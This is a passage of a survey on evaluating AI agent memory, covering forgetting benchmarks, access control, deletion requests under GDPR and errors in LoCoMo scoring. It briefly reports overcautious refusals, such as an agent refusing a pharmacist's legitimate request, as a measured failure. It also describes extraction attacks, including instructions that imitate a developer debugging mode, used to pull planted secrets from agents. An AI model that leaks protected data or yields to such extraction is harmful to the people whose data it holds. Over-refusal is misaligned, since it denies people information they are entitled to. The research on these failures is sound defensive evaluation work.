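$$\frac{\text{found}}{\text{told}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{kept}}{\text{told}}}_{\text{retention}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{found}}{\text{kept}}}_{\text{recall among survivors}} = \frac{4}{10} \times \frac{4}{4} = 0.4$$

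### Retention under a storage limit

Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, measured these two factors separately. In each of 300 episodes, the memory receives ten facts one at a time and must select which to keep before it receives two questions. It then returns three facts for each question.

| Facts kept | Facts returned | Needed fact returned |
|---|---|---|
| The last five | The latest three | 31.3% |
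| The last five | The three most similar to the question | 46.8% |
| All ten | The three most similar to the question | 100% |

The first and last rows differ by 68.7 points. Searching by similarity adds only 15.5 of those points when both systems keep the same facts, and the other 53.2 come from keeping everything. In an earlier version of the evaluation, Huang mistakenly attributed the whole difference to similarity search.

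With the five-fact limit, the needed fact survived for 281 of the 600 questions (46.8%), and the similarity search found it every time. All 319 failures came from deletion, yet recall measured only on the surviving facts would be perfect. A stronger search model also reached 46.8%.

The facts were short, uniform sentences that made searching trivially easy. When Huang used ordinary text from Wikipedia, the stronger model beat simple word matching by 6 points when everything was kept and by 1.7 points when memory was limited. Its score still never exceeded the retention rate. That ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any agent, whereas the 46.8% reflects a memory that can hold half of what it receives.

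*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) measures loss more directly, as the number of required memories a system destroys for each slot it frees. This measure can show whether a signal such as Memory Worth picks the right records to remove. In one test, withholding more records to learn their value led the system to destroy ten required memories instead of six.

### Memora

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) scores both errors in an agent's replies. Its benchmark, Memora, simulates conversations with ten users over a week, a month or a quarter. The users add, change and withdraw facts, and a log records what is true at each point. The quarterly version has about 2,000 sessions per user. The test questions require the agent to recall facts, reason over them (for example, to work out what is left of a budget) or recommend something.

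Each question comes with presence criteria, which list valid information the reply must contain, and absence criteria, which list obsolete information it must leave out. Three language models judge every criterion and the majority decides. Their judgments agreed with human annotators' 88.3% of the time on average. The score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), is

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\big(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1-\text{FAA})\big) \qquad\qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

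where MPA is the share of presence criteria that the reply meets, FAA is the share of absence criteria it meets, and the two $N$s are the numbers of criteria of each kind.

Suppose a courier asks Dana's assistant for delivery instructions. The reply should contain her new address, her preference for afternoons, the door code and her phone number. It should leave out her old address and an old door code. The assistant gives everything valid except the phone number, but it also gives the old address. MPA is 3/4, FAA is 1/2 and $\lambda$ is 2/6, so

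$$\text{FAMA} = 0.75 - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.58$$

The penalty simplifies to the number of obsolete items in the reply divided by the total number of criteria. In this example, each obsolete item therefore lowers the score by 1/6, while each missing valid item lowers it by 1/4. Whenever a question has criteria for both valid and obsolete items, leaving out a valid item lowers the FAMA score more than including an obsolete one.

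FAMA also can't go below zero, which hides a difference that matters to a courier. If the reply needs only the new address and must leave out only the old one, the possible scores are:

| Reply | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both addresses | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither address | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old address | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FAMA gives the same score to an assistant that admits it doesn't know the address and one that sends the parcel to the wrong house. Reporting MPA and FAA alongside FAMA distinguishes the two cases.

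Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. These are the monthly results, summed over the three kinds of question, so the maximum is 300:

| Memory system | Presence only | FAMA |
|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 132.2 | 101.1 |
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 82.5 |
| Memobase | 107.2 | 85.6 |
| Nemori | 105.4 | 90.0 |
| Mem0 | 78.6 | 57.3 |

Nemori rises from fifth to second because its replies contain less obsolete information.

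The average penalty for the memory systems rose from 18.2 points in the weekly version to 29.5 in the quarterly one. For language models that read the conversations directly, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues explain that the longer histories exceeded the models' context, so the models lost valid and obsolete information together. A low penalty can therefore mean that a system has lost nearly everything.

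Poor forgetting was the main problem in recommendation, but not in recall or reasoning. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 errors from each task, using the best memory system for that task. Outdated memory caused 16 of the recommendation errors, while incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors.

### Which error costs more?

*Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) uses Memora's data to compare two ways of handling records already identified as obsolete. One removes them before ranking, and the other only lowers their rank. A small model's replies contained 91.9% of the current values with removal and 89.5% with lower ranks, so a score for recall alone would rate the two methods almost equally. But the replies left out 100% of the obsolete values with removal and only 71.2% with lower ranks.

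Real systems have to work out which records are obsolete, and they make mistakes. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested how such mistakes affect answers by deleting records labelled as outdated and comparing the answering model's accuracy with its accuracy on the full, unlabelled set. With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points across three models. When each label had a 50% chance of being replaced with a wrong one, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

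Vinayaka then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only one kind of labelling error at a time. These are the changes in accuracy from deletion, in points:

| Error rate | Outdated records wrongly kept | Current records wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 | +4.7 |
| 40% | +10.7 | −3.3 |

Losing a current record did more damage, which supports the direction of FAMA's weighting. But Vinayaka's benchmark counts every wrong answer equally, and for Dana's assistant an old address is worse than a missing one. The weights should depend on how much harm each error does in the application.

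Bad labels can also lower accuracy when nothing is deleted. With GPT-4o-mini, keeping every record and adding labels raised accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were right and lowered it by 11.8 points when they were worst. Vinayaka suggests testing deletion on a sample of questions first and using it only if it helps. Across six levels of label quality, this method gave 65.5% accuracy on new questions, against 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for always keeping everything without labels.

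### MemoryAgentBench

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which includes a test of "selective forgetting". The agent receives a long list of numbered statements, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is told that higher numbers are newer. It then answers questions that need either one fact (single-hop) or several (multi-hop).

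On lists of 262,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini with the whole list in its context did best, correctly answering 78% of single-hop questions but only 28% of multi-hop ones. Mem0 scored 18% and 2%. o4-mini's multi-hop score fell from 80% on lists of 6,000 tokens to 14% on lists of 32,000.

Later results raise doubts about what the test measures. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that keeps the newest statement of each fact and looks up the answer, without using a language model. Across all four list lengths, it answered 80.3% of the 800 questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.0% correctly.

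For 67 questions, the official answer seems to depend on an overwritten statement. One list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, yet the official answer is New Delhi. An agent that follows the instructions is marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the official answer to 10.4% of these questions, compared with 84.7% of those that the program solved.

Of the 67 questions, 34 are among the 100 multi-hop questions on the longest list. But the answer key doesn't explain all the low scores there, because Gemini also answered only 4 of the 36 that the program solved correctly.

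The test also doesn't check whether the agent has forgotten anything. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of deletion on request, points out that an agent can keep every old statement and still get full marks by answering with the new one. When a conference reviewer called the task "boutique", Hu, Wang and McAuley replied that every memory has finite capacity and must discard outdated information. Finite capacity is a good reason to test forgetting, but their score doesn't measure how much space a system frees.

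*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) presents ForgetEval, a benchmark that scores the retrieved records instead of the answer. A case passes only if the top ten records contain every required fact and no forbidden one. Two simple stores, one of which Yang develops, passed about 63% of 385 difficult cases. When a language model decided which records to update or delete, they passed 92% to 93%. MemPalace, which has no way to delete anything, passed none. Adding the language model made no difference to the two stores' scores on MemoryAgentBench's forgetting task.

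Requiring a system to pass both conditions is harder to game than averaging its scores on them. But a failure could come from either error, so evaluators should record which condition the system failed.

### Keeping the answer and losing the evidence

A memory can also keep a conclusion and drop what it was based on. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested whether an agent can then correct a mistake. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at \$4 and 9 pens at \$2. A note wrongly lists the pens' subtotal as \$27, so the model gets a total of \$55 instead of \$46. A new session then starts with only a short memory of the first, and the user says the subtotal for the pens is wrong.

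These are the shares of wrong answers on the arithmetic problems:

| Memory | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong total, no prices | 17% | 57% |

Neither model could find the right total from an empty memory or from one that held a wrong total. With the empty memory, both declined to answer every time. With the wrong total, they sometimes gave a confident wrong answer instead, and all of Grok's wrong answers repeated the remembered number. When a memory of the same size kept the prices and dropped the total, the models answered 99% to 100% of the problems correctly.

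Four of the eight models that Kwon tested did worse with the wrong total in memory than with an empty memory. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases. In another test, the answer had to be a number, as a tool call might require, so the models could not decline. All six models in that test repeated the wrong total, at rates from 49% to 100%. With an empty memory they never gave that number, though a made-up total would be little better for the customer.

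In Kwon's test, the remembered total was always wrong by design. A summary with the right total would usually be more useful than no memory, so the result applies to memories that already contain a mistake. It still gives evaluators good reason to count wrong answers and refusals separately, which FAMA doesn't do, and to check whether an agent can correct a stored conclusion. A test that only checks whether the agent recalls the total would count a wrong total as successfully retained.

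### Should an agent delete at all?

The argument for deletion is that old records accumulate. Hu and colleagues list noise, slower retrieval and interference from outdated knowledge among the resulting problems. In StaleBench, overwriting reduced conflicts and storage.

StaleBench tests only for current values, so it does not penalize a system for deleting old ones. But if a parcel to Dana went missing in February, the shop needs to know where Dana lived then. Full history also lets a developer trace a mistake and undo it. If the assistant misheard Dana's new address and overwrote the old one, it has neither the correct address nor a record of what happened.

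Mem0 stopped overwriting memories partly to avoid such losses. *The token efficient memory algorithm* explains that Mem0's old system sometimes erased key information when it overwrote memories and sometimes deleted facts that mattered later. Mem0 reports that the redesign gained 20 points on LoCoMo and 26 on LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations. The redesign also changed retrieval, so the gains don't show what ending deletion contributed. The change also has a drawback, the higher contamination that Murshed found in the newer release.

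*AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using agents that carry out tasks on websites. Some agents rewrote their notes at every step, while others could only add to them, and the rest of the design was the same. The agents that only added notes had a task completion rate 4.09 percentage points higher and repeated fewer mistakes. The rewriting agents tended to delete facts they still needed and warnings about actions that had failed. They caught up only after training on examples that took far more resources to produce. These notes last for one task, in which few facts go out of date, so the result is weak evidence about how to handle a customer's records over several years.

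A system can also keep old records and leave them out of answers about the present. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, keep the full history and have a language model pick out what each question needs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy on questions about updated facts was 93.6% when the system suppressed replaced values and 60.3% when it didn't. On 100 multi-hop questions from MemoryAgentBench, the figures were 74% and 51%. The drawback is that a model must reread the stored history for each question.

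*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does more of its processing when a fact arrives. It stores each value with the period in which it held. If Dana moved, the system would close the period for her old address and open one for the new one, so a question about where she lived in February would still return the address she had then. The system keeps values from less trusted sources on file for audit but never retrieves them as facts.

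A version that also searches past conversations answered 91.1% of new questions about software projects correctly, compared with 83.3% for full replay. Islam and colleagues built those questions themselves. On 210 questions from LongMemEval, both methods scored 74.8%, but theirs gave the reader only 1% as much text. Like overwriting, their method fails when the system doesn't recognise that two statements describe the same fact. If one message mentions "inventory" and another "inventory-service", the system may store two separate facts and close neither.

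A fair comparison of these designs needs questions about the past as well as the present, and it should report how much text each system stores and reads. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that keeping everything also conflicts with requests for deletion. LEDGER treats a deletion request as a separate operation that erases a fact's past values along with its current one.

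## Why can accurate retrieval break rules on access and deletion?

Suppose a courier outside Dana's building asks a shop's AI assistant for her door code. An hour later, Dana's former housemate asks the same question in the same words. If the search doesn't filter by who is asking, it returns the same record at rank 1 both times, but only the courier should get the code.

Relevance depends on the query and the record, but permission also depends on who is asking, why they want the information, and whether Dana has asked the shop to delete the record. The best match for a question can therefore be a record the assistant must withhold.

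With ordinary relevance labels, the system that breaks the access rule scores higher. If the door code is the only relevant record, a system that returns it to both people has an nDCG of 1.0 each time. A system that withholds it from the housemate scores 1.0 and 0, an average of 0.5.

Relabelling the code as irrelevant when the housemate asks doesn't solve this, because that question then has no relevant records. The ideal score in nDCG's denominator is zero, so nDCG is undefined. Precision is 0 whether or not the list contains the code.

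An agent can retrieve a record and still refuse to share it, so a retrieved list that includes the door code is a risk but not yet a violation. To count violations, an evaluator has to look at what the agent tells each person.

### Retrieving more can leak more

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Workday, measured both useful recall and leakage. The researchers planted random strings, such as a made-up session token, in users' past conversations. They then asked the agent ordinary questions about the user and separately tried to extract the strings by asking for them directly, asking what it remembered, and giving it instructions that imitated a developer's debugging mode.

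With the raw conversation in memory and Gemma 3 12B as the reader, increasing the number of retrieved chunks from one to six raised correct answers to the ordinary questions from 46% to 66%, and successful extraction of the secret from 47% to about 90%. A larger set of chunks is more likely to include the secret as well as the answer.

Retrieving more can also prevent a leak, because permissions are often stored as records too. Dana may have told the assistant in March that her housemate had moved out and should no longer get the door code. A search for "door code" might miss that message, and the assistant would then have no reason to refuse the housemate.

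### GateMem

*GATEMEM* (2026) presents a benchmark for assistants that many people share. It has 91 episodes in medical, office, education and household settings. Episodes average 223 turns and 13 people, who add facts, change permissions and ask for deletions.

At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, one of these people asks the agent a question. The agent sees the access policy and knows who is asking, but it doesn't know what the checkpoint is testing. It has to choose one of four actions:

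| Action | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Answer | The person may have the information |
| Answer with details removed | The person may have only a summary |
| Refuse | The person may not have the information |
| Report no memory | The information has been deleted or was never available |

The 728 utility checkpoints test whether the agent helps people who are entitled to an answer. Another 727 test access control, and 763 test whether anyone can recover information after a request to delete it. With $N_u$, $N_a$ and $N_f$ for these three numbers, the measures are

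$$U = \frac{\#\{\text{right action and complete answer}\}}{N_u}$$

$$A = \frac{\#\{\text{protected information leaked, or neither refused nor redacted}\}}{N_a}$$

$$F = \frac{\#\{\text{deleted information recovered, or any action but "no memory"}\}}{N_f}$$

$$\text{Score} = U\,(1-A)\,(1-F)$$

The published results are more lenient than these formulas because their $A$ and $F$ count only leaked content and ignore wrong actions. Still, the content of a reply matters more than its label. In one medical episode, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. The agent using A-Mem labelled its reply as redacted, but told the relative that the chart was for the infection.

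A language model judged the replies. Human annotators agreed with it at least 97.7% of the time on every label in a sample of 289 replies from one run.

These are the scores in percent, averaged over the four settings. Filtered retrieval uses the asker's identity and the access rules to remove records before the model reads them.

| Memory | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
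|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 65 | 70 | 56 | 47 | 30 | 27 |
| Plain retrieval | 37 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Filtered retrieval | 34 | 34 | 31 | 24 | 14 | 16 |
| A-Mem | 37 | 38 | 29 | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| Mem0 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| REMem | 27 | 33 | 24 | 19 | 6 | 11 |

(REMem stores events and facts in a graph. The row gives its version that searches repeatedly, which did better than the single-search version with every model.)

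The full-history method has the highest average with all six models, although it gives the reader every protected and deleted fact. With GPT-4o-mini, it also uses 4,000 to 7,600 tokens per question, compared with 1,000 to 2,900 for the other methods.

The averages conceal very different failures, as some of the individual results show (again in percent):

| Model, setting and memory | $U$ | $A$ | $F$ | Score |
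|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medical, full history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4, medical, plain retrieval | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.4, medical, filtered retrieval | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4, office, full history | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4, office, filtered retrieval | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, office, full history | 88.3 | 69.0 | 64.9 | 9.6 |

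In the medical setting, GPT-5.4 leaked less than half as often with the full history as with plain retrieval. Part of the reason may be that a short list of retrieved records leaves out facts the agent needs to withhold something safely. *GATEMEM* reports such omissions in a test that varied the number of retrieved records between 5 and 40.

In the office setting, GPT-5.4 leaked slightly more with the full history than with plain retrieval (33.9% against 29.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 88% of legitimate office questions well but leaked in over two thirds of the access tests. It would score almost as high as GPT-5.4 on a test of recall alone.

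Filtering reduces leaks but also removes information that people are entitled to. In one case, an agent with filtered retrieval refused a pharmacist's request for a patient's current medication card, which the pharmacist had the right to see.

Many of the questions are deliberate attempts to get around the rules, such as asking for a yes or no about a deleted detail. Ordinary users would ask fewer of those, so the leak rates don't estimate how often a deployed assistant would leak.

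### Why multiply the three parts?

An agent that refuses every request never leaks anything, so $U$ is 0 and both $1-A$ and $1-F$ are 1. Its average over the three parts would be 0.67, but its product is 0. Multiplying also penalises uneven results:

| System | $U$ | $1-A$ | $1-F$ | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but leaky | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.405 |
| Even | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.767 | 0.448 |
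| Safe but unhelpful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.405 |

All three systems have the same mean, and the even one has the highest product. The other two have the same product, even though the leaky system reveals protected information in half the access tests and the unhelpful one in a tenth of them, a difference that would matter to a hospital.

The product can also be higher for a system that leaks more. If the leaky system improved its $1-A$ from 0.5 to 0.6, its product would be 0.486, above the even system's 0.448, although it would still leak twice as often. GPT-5.4's office results come close to such a case. Its scores for full history and filtered retrieval differ by half a point, while the leak rates are 34% and 20%. An organisation with a firm limit on leaks should first apply it to $A$ and $F$, then compare $U$ only among the systems that pass.

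### Information that suits one task and not another

GateMem's access rules mostly concern who is asking. Sometimes, though, the agent is acting for the right person and must decide what to tell someone else. For example, Dana's assistant should give the courier her door code without mentioning that she is away until Friday, but it might need to tell the person who waters her plants about her absence.

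*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity as saying that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits people's roles, the purpose and the prevailing norms. The theory doesn't divide facts into public and private ones.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on this theory. It uses 10 fictional people with about 147 attributes each, such as an income or a diagnosis. For each person, the model being tested writes messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or booking a medical check-up. On average, a message needs about 7 of the attributes and should leave out 84. For example, a person's high blood pressure belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to their financial adviser.

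GPT-5 made the labels from the viewpoints of people who care a lot, somewhat or little about privacy. The researchers kept a label only when all three viewpoints agreed, so the test covers fairly clear cases.

Every attribute is in the prompt, so recall is perfect and any failure comes from the reader. The two measures are

$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \max_{t \in T_a,\ i \le n} R(y_{t,i},\, a) \qquad\qquad \text{Completeness} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in S_t} R(y_t,\, a)$$

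$R(y, a)$ is 1 if message $y$ reveals attribute $a$. $A$ is the set of attributes that at least one task should leave out, $T_a$ is the set of tasks that should leave out $a$, and $S_t$ is the set of attributes that task $t$ needs. The model writes $n$ messages for each task. Violation@n is the share of attributes in $A$ that the model reveals in at least one message for a task that should leave them out, while completeness is an average.

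| Model | Violation@5 (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69 | 58 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's result may be flattering, since it also made the labels.

The violation rates are cumulative, so they are higher than the chance that any single message leaks an attribute. The average attribute should be withheld in about 26 tasks, and five attempts at each make 130 messages in which it could leak. If leaks were independent and every attribute equally likely to leak, a 0.2% chance per message would expose a quarter of the attributes at least once. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% over one task with one attempt, and 9.6% over 40 tasks with one attempt each. The cumulative rate is arguably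 the one that matters to someone who uses an assistant for years, because nobody can take back a disclosure.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models tend to pick the right subject and then share too much about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial details the office needed and revealed 14% of those it didn't. One message to a landlord mentioned that the tenant had lost a nursing licence.

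Asking GPT-5 to prioritise privacy reduced both violations and completeness. The trade-off is weaker across the eight models, where the correlation between violations and completeness is only 0.35. GPT-5 was about as complete as Qwen3 32B with far fewer violations, so a better model can commit fewer violations without being less complete.

Stored preferences cause similar problems. *BenchPreS*, a benchmark of messages to third parties, found that models that follow a user's stored preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong. A score for using memory would count both the appropriate and the inappropriate uses as successes.

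### Two meanings of deletion

If Dana asks the shop to delete her old address, she could mean that the assistant should never mention it again, or that the shop should erase it everywhere it is stored. GateMem tests whether the assistant still mentions it. An agent with the full history passes if it reports no memory of the address, even though the address is still in its prompt. *GATEMEM* says that the benchmark doesn't certify erasure from databases, indexes, caches or summaries.

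Deletion has to be tested through an assistant's behaviour because people usually have no other way to check it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants this way in June and July 2026. The researchers told each assistant about two invented people, using details unusual enough that it would be unlikely to guess them. They then deleted all of its memory and questioned it. On average, ChatGPT still revealed 17.8% of what they asked about, Replika 15.4%, Copilot 10.4%, Gemini 3.7% and Claude 2.1%.

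The test used only two invented people, and the results varied with how the assistants had learned the details. On direct questions, Copilot revealed 23.8% of the details when they had come up naturally and 1.9% when they came from pasted text with phrases such as "remember this". The ranking of the assistants could easily change, but all of them revealed some details.

An outside test can't show where the information survived. Chen and colleagues could trace this, because they had built the memory themselves. Their system can store the raw conversation or summaries made from it. They planted secrets as before, deleted them in several ways, and tried again to extract them. These are the shares of secrets that they could still recover:

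| What the deletion covered | Gemma, raw text | Gemma, key-fact summaries | GPT-4o-mini, raw text | GPT-4o-mini, key-fact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 70% | 20% |
| Raw text only | 0% | 21% | 0% | 22% |
| Raw text and summaries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the raw text left the secret recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases, the same as deleting nothing. The rate was this low only because most summaries had never included the secret. When a summary did include it, deleting the original message made no measurable difference.

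Three methods each brought recovery down to zero: rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, removing the secret from the summaries as well, and replacing it with a redaction mark. This test used only 50 conversations and counted a secret as recovered only if the agent repeated it exactly, so it could miss a real fact, such as a diagnosis, that survived in other words.

To reach every copy, a system needs a record of which summaries came from which messages. *Always-On Agents* points out that summarising often destroys this information. The shop's assistant might write "Dana has moved from Mill Road to the centre" in a customer profile. Unless it also records which message the sentence came from, it won't find the copy in the profile when someone later asks it to delete that message.

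### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, when it has processed them unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for keeping the data.

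The right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The shop might have to remove Dana's old address from the assistant's memory but still keep it on an invoice for the tax authorities. A deletion test that counts every surviving copy as a failure would be stricter than the law. Article 19 also requires the organisation to tell those it has passed the data to, such as a courier company, about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

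Article 17 covers the data, not what an agent says. An assistant that keeps the old address but never mentions it could therefore get a perfect $F$ in GateMem while the shop breaks the law.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied these rules to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to the guidance, developers must design an agent's memory from the start so that people can exercise their rights, including erasure. The guidance advises organisations to separate memory by purpose and set a time limit for each category of data. It also describes activity logs as a "shadow memory". Logs help an organisation investigate mistakes, but the log of a language model that serves several purposes can collect personal data from all of them.

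The guidance also recommends letting users switch off lasting memory where the task allows it. According to a footnote, this is different from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

Erasing a record from a memory store should at least be easier than removing it from a trained model. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warns that erasing data from a model may require retraining or deleting the whole model. An organisation that trains a model on its customers' conversations loses this advantage.

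### How much research covers access and deletion

*Always-On Agents* classifies 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the operations they deal with. A work can count under more than one:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving records | 269 |
| Writing records | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Undoing the effects of a bad record | 27 |

Only 72 of the works consider authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, and most of its search rounds targeted work on governing memory, so the imbalance in the whole field may be larger. But the imbalance is shrinking, as the share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or undoing rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

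None of the benchmarks in the survey combines real actions, a privacy boundary and recovery from a bad memory. A test that combined all three could check whether a shop's assistant can find and cancel the booking after sending a parcel to an address that Dana had asked it to delete.

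## What should an evaluation of agent memory report?

The simplest evaluation would report one number, the share of tasks the agent completes. Dana's shop wants parcels to reach the right house, and task success measures that. It needs no relevance labels, works for any kind of memory, including a file of notes that has no ranked list, and counts a failure whatever the cause. A shop choosing between two finished assistants would probably learn more from running both on a few hundred past orders than from any retrieval score.

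Every evaluation should therefore report task success. But task success alone doesn't show a developer what to fix, and it can hide serious failures.

### What a success rate mixes together

An agent can fail because it never stored a fact, didn't find it, or didn't use it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured these failures separately using 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them in advance. When a model condensed the history into notes, writing the notes lowered accuracy by 47 points, which was 80% of the total loss. When the system searched raw chunks of the history instead, failed searches lowered accuracy by 36 points, or 81% of the loss. The second system therefore mainly needs a better search engine, which would do little for the first.

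A capable model can also succeed without its memory, and the tasks where it does are hard to filter out. *MEMORA* (2026), a benchmark of memory from first-person video (unrelated to Memora, the forgetting benchmark), has a control in which the model answers multiple-choice questions without any memory. The paper warns that a wrong answer in this control doesn't prove that the question depends on memory. A right answer may also be a guess.

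Rare violations barely change an average. If 10 of 1,000 requests come from people who shouldn't get the information, an assistant that gives it to all ten but handles every other request well has a 99% success rate. *WorldMemArena* reports a less extreme real case. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best average of five models but did very badly on questions whose answer was never in memory, which it should have declined to answer.

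Violations therefore need many tests of their own. If an agent leaks nothing in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is roughly $3/n$, so after 50 clean tests the true rate could still be about 6%.

### LoCoMo's answer key and its judges

A success rate is also only as accurate as its scoring. LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long conversations, is a useful example because many memory systems report scores on it.

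penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found errors in 99 of the 1,540 answers that researchers normally use, or 6.4%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation only has "this beauty" and a caption about a red sports car. The model name comes from a search term for stock photos that no memory system ever receives. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, had experts check 314 of LoCoMo's questions and found 19 faulty answers, a similar rate.

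LoCoMo has another 446 questions that test whether a system declines to answer. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), the answer key is blank for 444 of them. Researchers often leave this category out, so published LoCoMo scores usually don't measure whether a system declines to answer.

The language models that judge the answers make mistakes in both directions. penfieldlabs wrote deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 63% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name, but accepted most of the merely vague answers. This may be partly due to the prompt. Under the judge prompt in *Cognis* (2026), adapted from Mem0's, an answer is accepted if it touches on the same topic as the correct one.

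Yu and colleagues found the opposite problem with LoCoMo's original prompt and a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of 3,768 verdicts on real answers, 294 were wrong, and 293 of those rejected a correct answer. Correcting them raised the systems' scores by 4 to 11 points and changed some rankings. NanoMemory went from one point ahead of a plain search that returned 20 messages (68% against 67%) to two points behind it (72% against 74%).

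Comparing a model judge's grades with human grades helps, but people can follow a faulty answer key. In a case from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), two human annotators marked an answer wrong because the key gave a Sunday. The model judge correctly accepted the answer because the conversation pointed to Saturday.

Competing companies have also published very different scores for the same product. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, compared their system with several others, including Zep. In a reply, Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, the company objected that the test had given both speakers the role of the user and had put dates in the message text instead of in Zep's date field. Hebb Mind, a rival project, reports that Zep's own first figure was 84% and that someone else recalculated it as 58.44%. Zep has since corrected that figure, and a later product page, Zep's *Agent memory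 built for production*, gives a much higher one:

| Zep's accuracy on LoCoMo | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 65.99% | Chhikara and colleagues |
| 84% | Zep's first figure |
| 58.44% | The recalculation of Zep's first figure |
| 75.14% | Zep's corrected figure |
| 94.7% | Zep's later product page |

Zep has changed its product, so some of the final rise may be real. But if 99 answers in the key are wrong, a system that always answered correctly would score about 93.6%. A score of 94.7% means the judge accepted about 1,458 answers, including at least 17 to questions where the key is wrong. Either the judge was lenient or the system repeated the key's mistakes.

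Mem0 reports 91.6% for its own system and acknowledges that it and Zep still disagree about methods. Zep points out in its reply that giving the model the whole conversation scored about 73% in Mem0's paper, compared with 68% for Mem0's best version. This is possible because the conversations average only about 16,000 tokens, according to LoCoMo's original paper, *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*.

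Small differences between systems' scores mean little even when the answer key has no errors. At 75% accuracy, 1,540 independent questions give a 95% interval of about two points either way, and LoCoMo's questions are not independent because they share ten conversations. Penfield calculates in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems on single LoCoMo categories are indistinguishable from noise. Zep reports a margin of error of 0.17 points on its corrected score, which is far too small to include this sampling uncertainty and presumably covers only variation between repeated runs.

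### Retrieval scores as diagnostics

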